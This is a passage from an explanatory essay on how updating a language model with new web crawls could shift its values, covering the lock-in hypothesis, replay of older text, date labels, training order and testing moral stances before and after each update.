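The threshold follows from the model's assumptions about its users, who never talk to one another, never check where the system got its answer and never lower their trust in it. People don't usually behave this way. The model also requires a correct answer, which a moral question may not have. A simulation with 100 users played by AI and an AI "authority" also ended in near agreement, but the researchers had instructed the users to consult the authority and told them how much to trust it.

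"The Lock-in Hypothesis: Stagnation by Algorithm" also analyzes real conversations from WildChat. The variety of concepts in users' messages dropped after some new GPT versions came out and stayed lower, which fits the hypothesis that feedback between models and users entrenches existing beliefs. In other cases variety increased over time. A new version can also attract different users or tasks, so the drops aren't strong evidence that anyone's beliefs had narrowed.

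Those who would rather keep an assistant's values fixed can argue that text on the web doesn't represent public opinion. Anyone can publish thousands of pages, which AI has made easy, and many careful publishers have opted out of crawling. A developer who lets new crawls shape an assistant's values therefore gives extra weight to whoever writes the most text that crawlers can reach. Frequent updates could also pick up a moral panic that would look foolish a year later. But a fixed collection isn't neutral either, since its writers are also unrepresentative and it reflects the passing moods of the years it covers.

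A developer could take new facts from the web but change the assistant's values only through a deliberate decision, explained in public. This middle course between updating everything and updating nothing seems the most defensible, but it depends on keeping facts and values separate in training. The experiments with ordinary instruction data show how easily a dataset meant for one purpose can change a model's stance on something else.

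### What a developer could do

Replay has the best evidence behind it. An even mix of new and old text worked well in *TiC-LM*, although worse results on PyTorch and Stack Overflow suggest that the right share differs by subject. Replay would also slow changes in a model's values in either direction, so it would limit the effect of a brief panic but also delay adaptation to a lasting change in opinion.

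Old data may also become harder to keep. By August 2025, sites had blocked Common Crawl from the pages that supplied more than 20% of the text collected before 2024 in FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb. Replaying this text means using pages whose owners have since asked crawlers to stay away, but dropping it would change the mix of sources again.

Date labels might let a model store an old norm and a new one without averaging them. The labels probably work only if updates also replay older text, because the models in *Specialists Learn Faster* learned to rely strongly on the year only when trained on text from different years mixed together. An update containing only 2026 text would not provide that mix. Li and colleagues suggest adding dates to their training documents but did not test this. Using crawl dates as the labels would mark many old pages as recent.

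Developers also have considerable control over what the model trains on last. Given Bergsma and colleagues' findings about position, a developer could put new web pages somewhat before the end and finish on a fixed, carefully chosen mixture, or leave new pages out for a few months to see whether a sudden change in tone lasts. Models seem to lose little when developers are selective. In experiments by Öncel and colleagues, most models learned about as much from 6 billion tokens of the best educational pages as from 40 billion tokens of a broader selection. However, filtering for educational quality introduces its own biases, and nobody has shown that it keeps the balance of moral opinion unchanged.

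Even with these measures, the model's values need to be tested after each update. The tester should ask the same questions before and after the update, in many wordings, with and without a date. Testing both the base model and the finished assistant would show whether post-training had removed a shift or caused one. The questions that *ProgressGym* condenses into 19 numbers are a possible starting point, but the tester should also report results for individual questions, because opposite changes can cancel out in an average.

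The tester also needs to know how much the results vary by chance. When Öncel and colleagues repeated the update for two of their models, scores on recent news moved by 0.012 and 0.015, about a third of the average gain they had reported. A model's values may vary more or less than that. If a model approves of caning in 12% of wordings before an update and 6% after it, but a second run of the same update gives 11%, the developer doesn't yet have good evidence of a change.
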